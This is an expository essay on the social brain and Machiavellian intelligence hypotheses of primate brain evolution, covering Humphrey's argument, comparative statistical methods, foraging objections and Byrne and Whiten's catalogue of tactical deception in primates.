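# The social brain and Machiavellian intelligence hypotheses, and whether cooperative skill in AI can be separated from general capability

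## The claim that social life made primates intelligent, and how it is tested

The social brain hypothesis holds that the demands of living in bonded groups were the main cause of large brains in primates, including humans. The closely related Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis holds that intelligence evolved because animals in a group need both to outmanoeuvre one another and to form alliances. Many writers use the two names interchangeably. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, psychologists at the University of St Andrews, introduced the Machiavellian label in a book they edited in 1988. In the 1990s, the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar turned the idea into a testable claim about brains.

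The label "Machiavellian" misleads people. It goes back to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who used quotations from the political writer Niccolò Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose their allies. Machiavelli advised princes to be kind and generous as long as it benefited them, and Byrne, in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018), stresses that the hypothesis covers kindness as well as scheming. Monkeys groom unrelated companions who later back them in fights, and they approach valued partners in a friendly way soon after quarrelling with them. Psychologists also use "Machiavellianism" for something different, a human personality trait that consists of a readiness to set morality aside in order to manipulate people.

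### Food and tools, or companions

According to Byrne, most researchers until the 1980s assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with the physical world, which included finding and getting at food, remembering safe places and noticing danger. For human evolution, the usual version was "Man the tool maker", Oakley's phrase from 1949. On this view, complex societies were a by-product of technical intelligence.

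The ecological hypotheses are modern versions of the older view. Dunbar, in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998), sorts them into three. Fruit grows in scattered patches and does not last, so fruit eaters may need better memories than leaf eaters. Species that roam over large areas may need larger mental maps. Animals that have to extract their food, such as termites from a mound or fruit from a hard case, may face harder problems than animals that simply pick it. Under related hypotheses, the species with large brains may just be those whose diets supply enough energy to support them.

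Michael Chance and Allan Mead broke with the older view in 1953. Impressed by the manoeuvring of male baboons, they suggested that such social challenges might select for greater general intelligence. Alison Jolly went further in *Lemur social behavior and primate intelligence* (1966). The lemurs she studied, primates from Madagascar, were highly social but seemed inept with objects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that complex societies are a product of technical intelligence. Jolly proposed instead that social complexity comes first and general intelligence results from it. MacLean (2016) credits her with first formulating the idea, but Whiten and van de Waal, in *Social learning, culture and the 'socio-cultural brain' of human and non-human primates*, treat her work as a forerunner and call the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey the key originator. Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates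 are cleverer than their physical surroundings require.

Dunbar's main argument against the ecological view starts from the energy that brains use. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the energy a person takes in, so a large brain must bring a benefit that makes up for this. Cracking nuts might provide that benefit in capuchin monkeys, and fishing for termites might in chimpanzees, but all primates, including those that mostly eat leaves, have larger brains than other mammals. Dunbar finds it hard to believe that primates need larger brains to do the same ecological job as other mammals. The argument establishes that large brains need a strong benefit, but not what that benefit was.

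### What the claim could mean

Whiten and Byrne (1997), in *Machiavellian intelligence*, admit that their 1988 book did not contain a single clear definition of the hypothesis it named, and describe the label as "a banner for a cluster of hypotheses". Later summaries of the hypothesis differ as a result. Whiten and van de Waal list three versions from weak to strong, and their middle one is that social life moulded intelligence more than physical demands did. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On*, list three versions from the same 1988 source, but their middle one is that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence. Whether social life mattered more than physical demands is a different question from whether it selected for general intelligence, and Byrne separates the two in his retrospective.

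Social life may have been the main cause of intelligence or one cause among several. If it was the main cause, measures of social life should predict intelligence across species better than diet or range size does, and a clear case of animals that became intelligent for some other reason would count against the claim. If it was one cause among several, such a case would not count against it, and the prediction is only that more social species should be more intelligent, other things being equal. Byrne finds it hard to say when other things are equal. Orangutans are relatively solitary, while baboons cannot live outside a group. If orangutans consistently outperformed baboons, someone who thinks any two primates can be fairly compared would count that against the hypothesis, but someone who thinks apes should be compared only with other apes would not. He reports that over thirty years, different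 authors have made opposite choices on points like this.

The other question is what sort of ability social life produces. It might produce a module, a faculty that handles one kind of problem and little else. Animals from complex societies should then be better than others at tracking alliances or judging what a rival can see, but no better at opening a puzzle box. If social life instead produces general intelligence, which applies to social and non-social problems alike, the same animals should also be better with the puzzle box. That second result would be hard to interpret, because general intelligence could also have evolved through searching for fruit. The line between social and non-social skills is also not always clear. Byrne asks how to classify a feeding skill that an animal learns by watching a companion.

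### Brains as a stand-in for intelligence

The direct test would be to measure the intelligence of many species and see whether the social ones score higher. Byrne thinks the long history of attempts to rank species by their behaviour gives little confidence in the results. Researchers turned instead to brain size, which they can get from preserved specimens. Brain size is a poor substitute, because much of any brain runs the body and the senses, and nobody has a principled way to subtract that part. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) describes the relationship between brain size and cognition as "equivocal".

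Researchers usually use the average size of a species' groups as a proxy for social complexity, because the number of relationships grows faster than the number of members. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. Dunbar calls the measure "at best rather crude" and uses it because group size is one of the few social measures that field workers have recorded for many species. It makes sense only where animals know one another as individuals. A winter flock of finches may be huge but place almost no social demands on its members.

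Brain size itself comes in several versions, and the choice among them turns out to matter a good deal.

*Absolute brain size* is the brain's volume or weight. Larger animals have larger brains, partly because they have more body to manage, so ranking species by absolute size puts big animals near the top whatever their abilities.

*Relative brain size* is an attempt to remove that effect. Researchers plot brain against body on logarithmic scales, where the points for related species fall near a straight line,

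log(brain) = a + b × log(body),

and ask how far each species lies above or below the line. The ratio of actual to expected brain size is the encephalisation quotient. Byrne objects that equal quotients can hide large differences. Take a small monkey with an expected brain of 40 grams and an actual one of 60, and an ape with an expected brain of 240 grams and an actual one of 360 (the numbers are invented). Both have a quotient of 1.5, but the monkey has 20 grams to spare and the ape 120. If computing power depends on the number of components, the ape is far ahead. Byrne concludes that the quotient measures how much a species pays for its brain, and that absolute size is the better guide to what it gets. Dunbar adds a different complaint. Body size changes quickly in evolution and brain size slowly, so a lineage that shrinks, as the marmoset family did, ends up with a relatively large brain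 without having gained any brain at all.

*The neocortex ratio* is Dunbar's preferred measure. It is the volume of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. A brain of 100 cubic centimetres with 75 of neocortex has a ratio of 3. The argument for this measure is that the neocortex supports much of what we call reasoning and accounts for most of the growth of primate brains. Dunbar compares the neocortex with the medulla, an old structure at the base of the brain. The two are about the same size in insectivores, the group that includes shrews and hedgehogs, but the neocortex is 20 to 50 times larger in monkeys and apes and as much as 105 times larger in humans. Critics reply that the ratio rises with total brain size and may just reflect absolute size. Dunbar answers that the ratio does not correlate with the size of the rest of the brain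 within major groups of species, but he cites unpublished analyses for this and concedes that all the measures may be tracking absolute neocortex size. He also says he kept the ratio because it best predicted group size, which is a weak reason when the question is whether brains vary with group size.

Researchers who agree about the animals can still reach opposite conclusions about whether social life or diet better explains primate brain size, because they use different brain measures. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses and found that sociality correlates with absolute brain volume, neocortex size and the neocortex ratio, while diet correlates with relative brain size.

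### Why related species are not separate evidence

Correlating a measure of brains with a measure of groups across species overstates the evidence if each species is treated as an independent observation, as Felsenstein (1985) explained in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. Ordinary statistics assume that data points are independent, but species inherit most of their traits from ancestors they share with other species.

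Four invented species show the problem.

| Species | Group size | Neocortex ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey A | 52 | 2.5 |
| Monkey B | 48 | 2.7 |
| Lemur C | 12 | 0.9 |
| Lemur D | 8 | 1.1 |

The correlation across the four species is 0.975. By a standard test, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance is 0.025, which most journals would accept as significant. Within each pair, however, the species that lives in larger groups has the smaller ratio. This is true of monkey A compared with monkey B, and of lemur C compared with lemur D. The whole correlation comes from one old difference between monkeys and lemurs, which each pair inherited.

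Felsenstein's remedy, the method of independent contrasts, analyzes the differences between species instead of the species themselves. It needs a family tree with dates, and it assumes that traits drift up and down at random, so that the typical difference between two lineages grows with the square root of the time since they split. Suppose the two monkeys split 2 million years ago, the two lemurs also split 2 million years ago, and the monkey and lemur lineages split 33 million years ago. The calculation has three steps.

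1. Subtract within each pair. A minus B gives +4 in group size and −0.2 in neocortex ratio. The two lines have run separately for 2 + 2 = 4 million years, so divide by √4 = 2, which gives +2 and −0.1. The lemurs give the same figures.
2. Estimate the ancestor of each pair by averaging its descendants: 50 and 2.6 for the monkeys, 10 and 1.0 for the lemurs. Subtract to get 40 and 1.6.
3. Scale that old difference too. Each ancestor lies 31 million years from the monkey–lemur split, and the method adds 1 million years to each side because an average is only an estimate of the ancestor. The total is 64 million years, so divide by √64 = 8, which gives +5 and +0.2.

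Four species give three independent comparisons, two of which count against the hypothesis. The correlation across the three is 0.43, calculated through zero because the order of subtraction is arbitrary. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong more than half the time.

The correction has limits. If the old gap between monkeys and lemurs is made four times as wide for both traits, the corrected correlation rises back to 0.95, even though the gap is still a single event in evolutionary history. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) stress this problem with singular events and call their own field at times "sloppy when weighing evidence in support of causal hypotheses". The strongest evidence comes from repeated comparisons among close relatives that live differently, which is why MacLean calls the lemurs a natural experiment.

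Independent contrasts were the first of a family of phylogenetic comparative methods. *A Guided Tour of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* (Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) lists phylogenetic generalised least squares next in its timeline, in 1989. This form of regression accounts for the expected resemblance between relatives and lets a researcher include diet, group size and body size in the same analysis.

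### Which way the cause runs

A correlation that survives the correction means that brains and groups changed together along the family tree. Group living may have come first and favoured individuals with larger brains. Or brains may have grown for some other reason, such as a richer diet, which let animals keep track of more companions and so hold larger groups together. Dunbar's formulation is closer to the second account than the phrase "social brain" suggests, because he treats brain size as a limit on group size. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) combines the two directions. An ecological problem comes first, animals solve it by cooperating in a group, and the group needs larger brains to hold it together. On that account ecology and social life are successive steps in one history, so treating them as rival explanations is partly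 a mistake.

A third factor may also drive both group size and brain size. Dunbar mentions a proposal by the anthropologist Robert Barton that a move to daytime activity, with its reliance on colour vision, set off the growth of the primate neocortex. Many nocturnal primates are semi-solitary. If daytime activity favours both large groups and large visual brains, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, a study of African mole-rats, describes a similar case from earlier work on ground squirrels, in which social squirrels have larger brains in absolute terms only because they have larger bodies.

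The usual way to test for a third cause is to add it to the regression and see whether group size still predicts brain size. The re-analyses of diet and social life since 2017 have done this, with conflicting results. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) found an effect of each in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. A regression can only account for causes that someone has measured, and it tends to favour the one measured best. This puts the social hypothesis at a disadvantage, because its main variable is group size, a crude measure of social life. In phylogenetic path analysis, introduced in 2013, the researcher draws several diagrams of what causes what and checks which one fits the data. In Shultz and Dunbar's path analysis, the neocortex predicts group size. The method cannot identify a cause that the researcher left out of every diagram.

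## Humphrey's 1976 argument that apes are cleverer than their forests require

Humphrey (1976) argued for a social origin of intelligence in *The social function of intellect*. He had no comparative data to correlate and started from a puzzle. Apes in laboratories solve problems that look much harder than anything they meet in the forest, yet evolution should not leave animals with abilities they have no use for.

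Humphrey introduces the puzzle with a story about Henry Ford, which he tells as hearsay. Ford sent inspectors round the scrap yards of America to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They found that almost everything broke except the kingpins, which still had years of life in them. Ford decided the kingpins were too good for the job and ordered his factories to make worse ones. Humphrey thinks natural selection avoids the same kind of waste. He asserts this rather than arguing for it, but the energy that brains use gives it some support, since an animal that spends energy on brain tissue it never uses should lose out to one that doesn't.

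The argument then runs as follows.

1. Natural selection removes abilities that far exceed what an animal needs.
2. Apes in the laboratory show impressive powers of creative reasoning.
3. In the wild, apes get their food with techniques that they learn by trial and error or by copying, and these take little creative reasoning.
4. So apes must need creative reasoning for something other than getting food.
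5. The part of their lives that does call for it is dealing with one another.

This is an argument by elimination, so it fails if intelligence has another use that Humphrey did not consider, or if he ruled out food too quickly.

### What counts as creative reasoning

Humphrey complains that the usual definitions of intelligence assume that it is useful. The psychologist Alice Heim, for example, defined it in 1970 as the ability to grasp the essentials of a situation and respond appropriately. If "appropriately" means "adaptively", intelligence is useful by definition and nobody needs to ask what it is for. Humphrey instead says that an animal displays intelligence when it changes its behaviour "on the basis of valid inference from evidence". "Valid" means only that the inference is logically sound, which leaves open whether the animal benefits.

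That definition covers everything from simple association to formal logic, so he divides it. An animal uses low-level intelligence when it expects something to happen because similar things have happened before in similar circumstances. It uses high-level or "creative" intelligence when it infers that something will happen because a new combination of events entails it. A monkey that returns to a tree because it found figs there yesterday needs only low-level intelligence. It is reasoning creatively if it sees a rival set off towards the tree, knows that the rival likes figs, and concludes that the figs will soon be gone, although it has never lost figs this way before. The essay is about why any animal should need creative intelligence.

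Humphrey argues against a straw man who believes that creative intelligence is for practical invention, meaning new tools and new ways of getting food. He admits that he once held this view himself. His main evidence against it is the way chimpanzees use probes to fish termites out of mounds. The primatologist Geza Teleki tried to learn the skill but found no way of predicting which probe would work, where to push it in or how to twiddle it. He had to learn by trial and error or, better, by copying an old and experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. Humphrey puts the skill on a level with that of tits, small birds that learned to uncap milk bottles. People in northern Zaire bring termites up by beating on the mounds with sticks, which sounds like rain. Humphrey thinks this trick was more likely discovered by a lucky accident than by reasoning from the rain, and people now learn it from one another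 anyway.

He even suggests that good technique can replace intelligence. The chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania can copy their elders' methods, so they may have less need to be individually inventive than the neighbouring baboons. He adds that extra intelligence stops helping once an animal has mastered its practical problems, just as even Einstein could not score more than 100% in a school exam. During two months of watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, he saw them do little except eat, sleep and play. He thinks human hunter-gatherers also had lives easy enough to let them be intellectually lazy.

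An obvious reply is that someone watching Einstein through field glasses might also have thought him dull. Humphrey accepts the comparison, noting that Einstein did not need his genius for everyday practical affairs either. The puzzle is why apes and humans have more intelligence than such affairs require.

### Why company is harder than food

The straw man's setting is Robinson Crusoe's island before Man Friday arrives, where Crusoe has to find food, build shelter and avoid danger. Humphrey thinks Crusoe's life became really difficult only when Friday turned up, and would have become harder still with a Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday as well. He got the idea from watching monkeys at Madingley, near Cambridge, where his colleague Robert Hinde kept them in groups of eight or nine. The cages were almost bare, and Humphrey worried about what this did to the animals' minds. Then one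 day he noticed that although the monkeys had no objects to explore, they had one another: an infant was pestering its mother, two adolescents were in a mock battle, and an old male was grooming a female while another female tried to sidle up to him.

Each member of such a group gains from keeping the group intact and from exploiting the others in it. To do both, it must estimate the consequences of its own behaviour, what the others are likely to do, and whether it will gain more than it loses. Its evidence is ambiguous and soon out of date, partly because its own actions change the situation.

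Humphrey compares this with chess. A player planning ahead has to consider each available move, each reply the opponent might make, each answer to that reply, and so on. These possibilities form a decision tree rooted in the present situation. If a young monkey can approach a feeding adult, groom her first or wait, and the adult can respond to each of these in three ways, there are 9 possible outcomes after one exchange, 81 after two and 729 after three. A chimpanzee fishing for termites doesn't need to plan this way because the mound doesn't adapt to the chimpanzee's tactics.

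The comparison shows that social life could reward planning of this kind, but not that monkeys and apes plan. A monkey might get by on rules such as "stay near your mother's friends", learned by the same trial and error that Humphrey says apes use to find food. He judges foraging by how animals actually manage it, but social life by how hard it would be to do perfectly. The contrast between them would be much weaker if he had judged both the same way.

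### School first, rivalry second

Humphrey argues that a complicated society starts as a kind of school, where young animals learn how to get food. The group protects its young for long enough to let them experiment, and it brings them into contact with older animals whose techniques they can copy. Where technique matters for survival, selection favours longer childhoods and keeps experienced elders in the group. Infants, cousins, aunts and grandparents then have to tolerate and share with one another while also competing for food and mates, so each animal has to do well for itself without wrecking the group it depends on.

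Once a society is complicated enough, it becomes more so through a process Humphrey calls a ratchet. An animal's intellectual rivals belong to the same breeding community. If outwitting them brings social success, and social success brings more offspring, then heritable traits that help an animal outwit its fellows will spread. The next generation therefore faces cleverer rivals, and a level of ability that used to win is now average, so selection continues to favour animals that are a little cleverer than the rest. Learning to fish for termites does not set off the same process, because termite mounds do not become harder to fish as chimpanzees get smarter.

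The ratchet could stop because intelligence reaches a physiological limit or because it becomes a burden. Humphrey expects the burden to come first, because at some point settling a social argument must take more time than the animals have. Individuals that spend all morning socialising have to be twice as productive in the afternoon. He concludes that complex societies should evolve only where better technique makes work much more productive, as it did for human ancestors on the savanna. He would not expect them in the open sea, and concedes that dolphins and whales may be an unexplained exception. He also cites the primatologist Richard Wrangham's finding that the Gombe chimpanzees become much less sociable in a year of poor harvest.

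The ratchet explains why intelligence might keep increasing when the physical surroundings stay the same. But it assumes that animals differ in cleverness for heritable reasons, that the clever ones do better socially, and that doing better socially means more surviving young. Humphrey offers no measurements of any of these. His verbal argument also gives no way to work out how much socialising is too much, which later mathematical versions try to calculate.

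The chess comparison leaves out sympathy, which Humphrey considers crucial. A good chess player only wants to win, but social animals temper their selfishness with a tendency to identify with a partner and so make the partner's goals partly their own. His thesis is that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together", so the theory is at least as much about cooperation as about plotting. But sympathy affects what an animal wants, and Humphrey set out to explain an ability. An animal could have plenty of sympathy and still be hopeless at working out how to help. The ratchet, the part of his theory that best explains why ability increases, depends on animals outwitting each other. He does not say whether the benefits of cooperating well could drive a similar ratchet.

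### Bargaining with the weather

Humphrey thinks the intelligence people evolved for dealing with one another is essentially the same intelligence that later produced philosophy and science, but that it is badly suited to some of these uses. People dealing with one another rightly expect some give and take, and expect a problem to change in response to their attempts to solve it. They carry these expectations over to things that cannot respond. They try to bargain with nature through prayer and sacrifice. A gambler keeps betting on red because red has lost so many times, as if the roulette wheel might relent. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Wason, people who had to discover a mathematical rule tended to substitute a rule of their own, and one of them protested that "rules are relative".

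In Humphrey's account, mistakenly applying social thinking to things sometimes works. A gardener adjusts the watering and pruning to how the plants respond, and the plants' growth depends on what the gardener does. Humphrey sees this as close in structure to a simple social relationship, and he says the same of a potter with clay and a cook with soup. He suggests that agriculture and chemistry may have begun when people applied social thinking this way and got lucky.

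Humphrey describes an ability that applies to a very wide range of problems but keeps tendencies that evolved for dealing with other people. If it were confined to social problems, people could not apply it to soup at all, and if it were fully general, they should have no special tendency to treat the weather as a person.

The evidence for those habits is weak. The gambler may believe that a short run of spins has to even out, which is a mistake about chance and needs no social explanation. Wason's subjects may have been attached to their own guesses. The idea is also hard to disprove, because Humphrey attributes both failures, such as rain prayers, and successes, such as farming, to misapplied social thinking, and credits the successes to good luck.

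If these habits are real, skill with companions need not carry over to every other problem. The most socially gifted people might be unusually bad at accepting facts they can't change by negotiating.

### The social robot

In a postscript, Humphrey asks how his thesis could be tested. If it is right, species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. He names two species that seem not to fit. Wolves have complex societies but may not be correspondingly intelligent, and orang-utans are intelligent but may not have complex societies. He remarks that it is easy to find excuses for rejecting such counterexamples, and to find examples that support him, because researchers had no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

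Humphrey wants a laboratory test of social skill. The animal would have a goal that it could reach only by adapting its strategy to conditions that kept changing, partly because of its own behaviour and partly for other reasons. Its partner could be a "social robot", a computer-controlled device that behaves in a pseudo-social way, and he guesses that the animal would treat it as if it were alive. If his argument is right, the test of social skill should double as a test of high-level intelligence. The machine here is only the partner, and decades passed before anyone thought of giving such tests to machines.

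One attraction of the test is that every subject could face the same robot partner, which is impossible with live companions. The experimenter could also make the robot more or less responsive and see how the difficulty changed. But the test would need to be compared with an independent measure of high-level intelligence. Otherwise the claim that social skill and intelligence go together would be true by definition, which is Humphrey's own complaint about Heim. Even a strong correlation would not show whether social life or the search for food had produced the shared ability.

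The robot also makes it less clear what makes a problem social. Humphrey himself says that a gardener's plants respond to what the gardener does, and growing conditions also change for other reasons. A test that requires only a responsive partner might therefore measure skill at tasks like gardening rather than social skill.

### Is finding food easy?

Humphrey said that the gorillas' food was easy to harvest "provided they knew where to find it". The main objection to his argument starts from that condition. In *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus* (1981), the anthropologist Katharine Milton proposed that the distribution of plant foods in tropical forests stimulated mental development in primates. An animal that remembers where many kinds of plants grow, and when each fruits, can go straight to its food instead of wasting energy searching.

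She had followed howler monkeys and spider monkeys on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. In her Scientific American article *Diet and Primate Evolution*, she explains that the belief that food in the treetops is easy to get came partly from studies of howlers on the same island in the 1930s. The howlers she watched passed over a lot of food that looked good and went out of their way for particular items. Plants protect their leaves with fibre and with chemicals that range from unpleasant to lethal. Fruit has plenty of energy but little protein, so fruit eaters also need other foods. Trees of any one species are far apart and fruit only in season.

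The two monkeys are about the same size but deal with these problems differently. Howlers eat a lot of young leaves and digest them slowly. Plastic markers that Milton hid in their food began to come out after about 20 hours, compared with 4 hours in spider monkeys. Spider monkeys live mainly on ripe fruit and often visit five, ten or more fruiting trees a day, while howlers tend to visit one or two. The spider monkey's brain weighs about twice as much as the howler's. Milton then checked published brain sizes and found that primates that eat higher-quality, more scattered foods generally have larger brains than others of similar body size.

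However, these two species differ in social life as well as diet, so a social brain theorist could also cite them as evidence. Spider monkeys look for fruit in small groups whose membership keeps changing, while howlers travel together. In the same Scientific American article, Milton suggests that a larger brain also helped spider monkeys to recognise members of their social unit and understand one another's food calls.

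Humphrey could also accept everything she says about food and keep his conclusion. He claimed that apes need little creative reasoning, but they could still need a lot of knowledge, such as where the fruit trees are. *Travel linearity and speed of human foragers and chimpanzees* lists bees, birds and elephants among the animals that use spatial memory to find food, so remembering places does not require an ape's brain. Some laboratory evidence also supports him. Dekleva, Dufour and colleagues (2011), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, hid two kinds of food that disappeared at different rates. To choose correctly between them, the chimpanzees had to take into account how long ago the experimenters had hidden the food. They failed, and instead found food by learning which locations yielded it, which is low-level intelligence in Humphrey's sense.

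Wild chimpanzees may do better. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, discuss a field study in which Karline Janmaat and colleagues followed five females for 275 days. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *The early chimp gets the fig*, the chimpanzees left their nests earlier when they were going to eat fruit that other daytime animals compete for, and had more often built those nests on the way to it. *What animals do not do or fail to find* explains why this could need flexible planning. Monkeys, hornbills and squirrels are more likely to turn up in fig trees than in the other trees where chimpanzees feed, so a chimpanzee that sets out late may find the figs gone.

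The field observations fit two accounts: the chimpanzee may work this out from the kind of fruit, the distance and the likely competition, which would be creative reasoning, or it may only have learned from many disappointments to hurry when breakfast is figs. The example also undermines the picture of Crusoe alone with nature, because other animals, such as hornbills, compete for the chimpanzee's food, and getting breakfast partly depends on what they will do. Hornbills do not breed with chimpanzees, though, so competing with them cannot set off the ratchet.

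Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, tested the fruit hypothesis more directly on Milton's island. For part of the year, most fruit-eating mammals there depend on one tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*. The researchers mapped nearly all the flowering *Dipteryx* trees with drones and analysed tracking data from 42 capuchins, spider monkeys, kinkajous and coatis. Kinkajous and coatis are relatives of the raccoon and have smaller brains than the two monkeys. Each species visited between 4 and 12 of the trees a day on average. Simulated animals that moved at random found fewer than one a day, so the real animals must have had a good idea of where to go.

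The researchers measured efficiency as the time an animal was active in the trees divided by the distance it travelled that day. If large brains help animals to find fruit, the monkeys should have been more efficient. Dividing the study's average times by its average distances gives about 39 minutes per kilometre for both coatis and spider monkeys, 26 for kinkajous, and 24 for capuchins, which have the largest brains of the four for their body size. Hirsch and colleagues found no significant advantage for the monkeys over the whole day, or over its first two or four hours, when the animals should have been hungriest.

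*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* had called for roughly this kind of comparison between primates and other mammals. Still, Hirsch and colleagues claim to have refuted a key assumption of the fruit hypothesis, and their result is narrower than that. Time spent in a tree doesn't measure calories eaten, and they concede that some species may eat faster or digest more of what they eat. Finding fruit is also simpler in a season when one kind of tree supplies most of it, because animals have little need to remember which of many species is ripe that week. Hirsch and colleagues themselves suggest that larger brains might help with timing. *Where and what?*, a study of three primate species, links eating fruit with more efficient foraging.

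Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson had raised a different objection in 1977, a year after the essay appeared. They argued that intelligent tool use evolved twice as an adaptation to seasonal foods that animals have to extract, once in the ancestors of capuchin monkeys and once in the line leading to apes and humans. Capuchins fit the hypothesis well because they have large brains and forage destructively, and *Habitual stone-tool-aided extractive foraging in white-faced capuchins, Cebus capucinus* describes them using stone tools in the wild. But *Seasonality, extractive foraging and the evolution of primate sensorimotor intelligence* reports that the hypothesis was not widely accepted for lack of data.

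*The conditions for tool use in primates* (van Schaik et al., 1999) argues that tool use in the wild depends on foods that need extracting, enough intelligence to pick up complex skills quickly, and companions tolerant enough to let others watch. On this account, Humphrey was right that apes learn their techniques largely from one another, but probably wrong that this makes intelligence unnecessary, because an animal has to be fairly clever to learn a complex skill by watching.

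### Does the surplus need explaining?

The objections so far accept that apes must have some use in the wild for whatever they can do in a laboratory. The Ford story makes this assumption look more secure than it is. Ford could make the kingpins worse without changing the rest of the car, but natural selection can reduce a surplus ability only if that ability varies separately from the ones an animal needs. People can read, but nobody supposes that reading was useful on the savanna. Reading relies on eyes, memory and language, which evolved for other purposes, and selection could not have removed the capacity to read without damaging them.

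Humphrey himself explains science and farming as by-products of an intelligence that evolved for dealing with people. He has to explain the apes' success in the laboratory the same way, since laboratory problems are mostly not social. But if reasoning about boxes and sticks can be a by-product of social life, it can equally be a by-product of remembering fruit trees or getting at termites. The apes' surplus intelligence shows that something selected for abilities with wide uses, but it cannot show what that was.

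Part of the surplus may also come from the laboratory. *Why human environments enhance animal capacities to use objects* (2018) argues, from keas (a kind of parrot) and apes, that animals living around people learn what many objects can do, partly by copying the goals and organisation of others' actions, and so become better at solving physical problems. If so, captive apes may develop abilities that no wild ape ever has. Surroundings also mattered greatly for Helen, one of Humphrey's own monkeys. After surgery removed her visual cortex, she showed no three-dimensional vision during years in a small cage, but she recovered it almost completely within weeks of going for walks in a field.

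An animal can go most of its life without using an ability that it needs to survive a bad season. Spider monkeys have to search out the last fruit in the forest when supplies run low, and extracting hard-to-reach foods may matter most in times of shortage. Somebody who watched gorillas for two months while food was abundant would have had little chance of seeing them use such abilities.

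## Deception among monkeys and apes: Byrne and Whiten's catalogue

Deception among monkeys is easy to miss because they use it only occasionally. They live with the same companions for years, and a monkey that deceives too often will stop fooling anyone. Byrne and Whiten came across a case while watching chacma baboons. A youngster they called PA approached an adult female who was feeding on a patch of loosened turf. She made no threat, but he screamed. The group's only adult male came running, the female retreated, and PA fed at the patch. The same thing happened two minutes later and again five minutes after that, when the male chased the female for 20 metres and jumped on her. In a similar case that Byrne describes in his retrospective, the rescuer was the young monkey's mother, who outranked the feeding adult.

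One such story proves little, since PA may just have been frightened. Many primatologists had similar stories, but each had only a few and hesitated to publish them. Byrne and Whiten therefore published their own and sent 115 primatologists a questionnaire asking for more. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) reported the 75 records they received, along with the few published cases they could find. They kept every submission, including the dubious ones, so that other researchers could argue about them.

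### What counted as deception

Byrne and Whiten defined tactical deception as an act from an animal's normal repertoire, used so that another animal is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. "Tactical" means that the animal can use the act deceptively when the situation suits, which excludes camouflage and fixed mimicry. The first version of the definition also required the deceptive use to be rare and the victim to be a familiar companion. Byrne and Whiten later dropped both conditions after critics objected. Bluffing, for instance, may become common if challenging a real threat can get an animal killed. The definition covers what an act achieves and leaves open whether the animal intends to deceive.

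They sorted the records into thirteen types within five broad classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Concealment | A female hamadryas baboon took 20 minutes to shift about 2 metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male out of her leader's sight. |
| Distraction | Figan, a chimpanzee, walked away from a feeding site, and the others followed. Ten minutes later he came back alone for the bananas. |
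| Creating an image | Yeroen, a chimpanzee hurt in a fight, limped for nearly a week, but only where his rival could see him. |
| Using a third party | PA screamed, and the adult male drove off the female. |
| Deflecting trouble onto a victim | A young male Japanese macaque, caught eating by a senior male, attacked a nearby female. The senior male joined the chase, and the young one went back to the wheat. |

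Observers sent in 33 reports of deception by chimpanzees, covering nine of the thirteen types, but only 2 by gorillas, covering two types. The number of people asked does not explain the gap, because the questionnaire went to 12 people who studied chimpanzees and 10 who studied gorillas. Closer observation may explain some of it, since all the chimpanzee examples came from captive animals or from wild ones that researchers fed, and observers had watched these unusually closely. Gorillas may also have less use for deception, because they live in small, stable families where cheating gains little and is hard to get away with. Baboons, macaques and their relatives showed all thirteen types, but 59 questionnaires had gone to people who studied them.

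Byrne and Whiten's next questionnaire therefore asked contributors how many hours they had spent observing the species. Adjusting for effort means comparing the number of records for a group of species with the number expected from how much that group was studied. In an invented example, if baboons accounted for 20% of all primate fieldwork but 40% of the records, observers would have recorded them deceiving twice as often as expected. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, a later analysis that made such an adjustment, still found disproportionately high levels of deception in baboons and especially in chimpanzees. It found no evidence of deception in strepsirhines, the group that includes lemurs. It attributed the differences more to savannah life and a larger neocortex than to any particular social structure, which is surprising for a theory about social life.

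The catalogue was part of a broader case for the social origin of intelligence. The 1988 volume reprinted the papers by Chance and Mead, Jolly and Humphrey alongside newer studies, and its editors argued that the idea deserved serious consideration. They also included Milton's argument about food. The second volume, subtitled *Extensions and Evaluations*, appeared in 1997 with a chapter by Robert Barton and Dunbar on the evolution of the social brain. In his own chapter, Byrne asked whether technical problems had also stimulated intelligence, and doubts that social problems were the only stimulus later grew.

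### Bigger neocortex, more deception

The records could also stand in for a good measure of social intelligence, which did not exist. Researchers had tested most mental abilities in only a few species, usually in laboratories, while the catalogue covered every major branch of the primates. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, used it to test whether species with larger brains deceive more.

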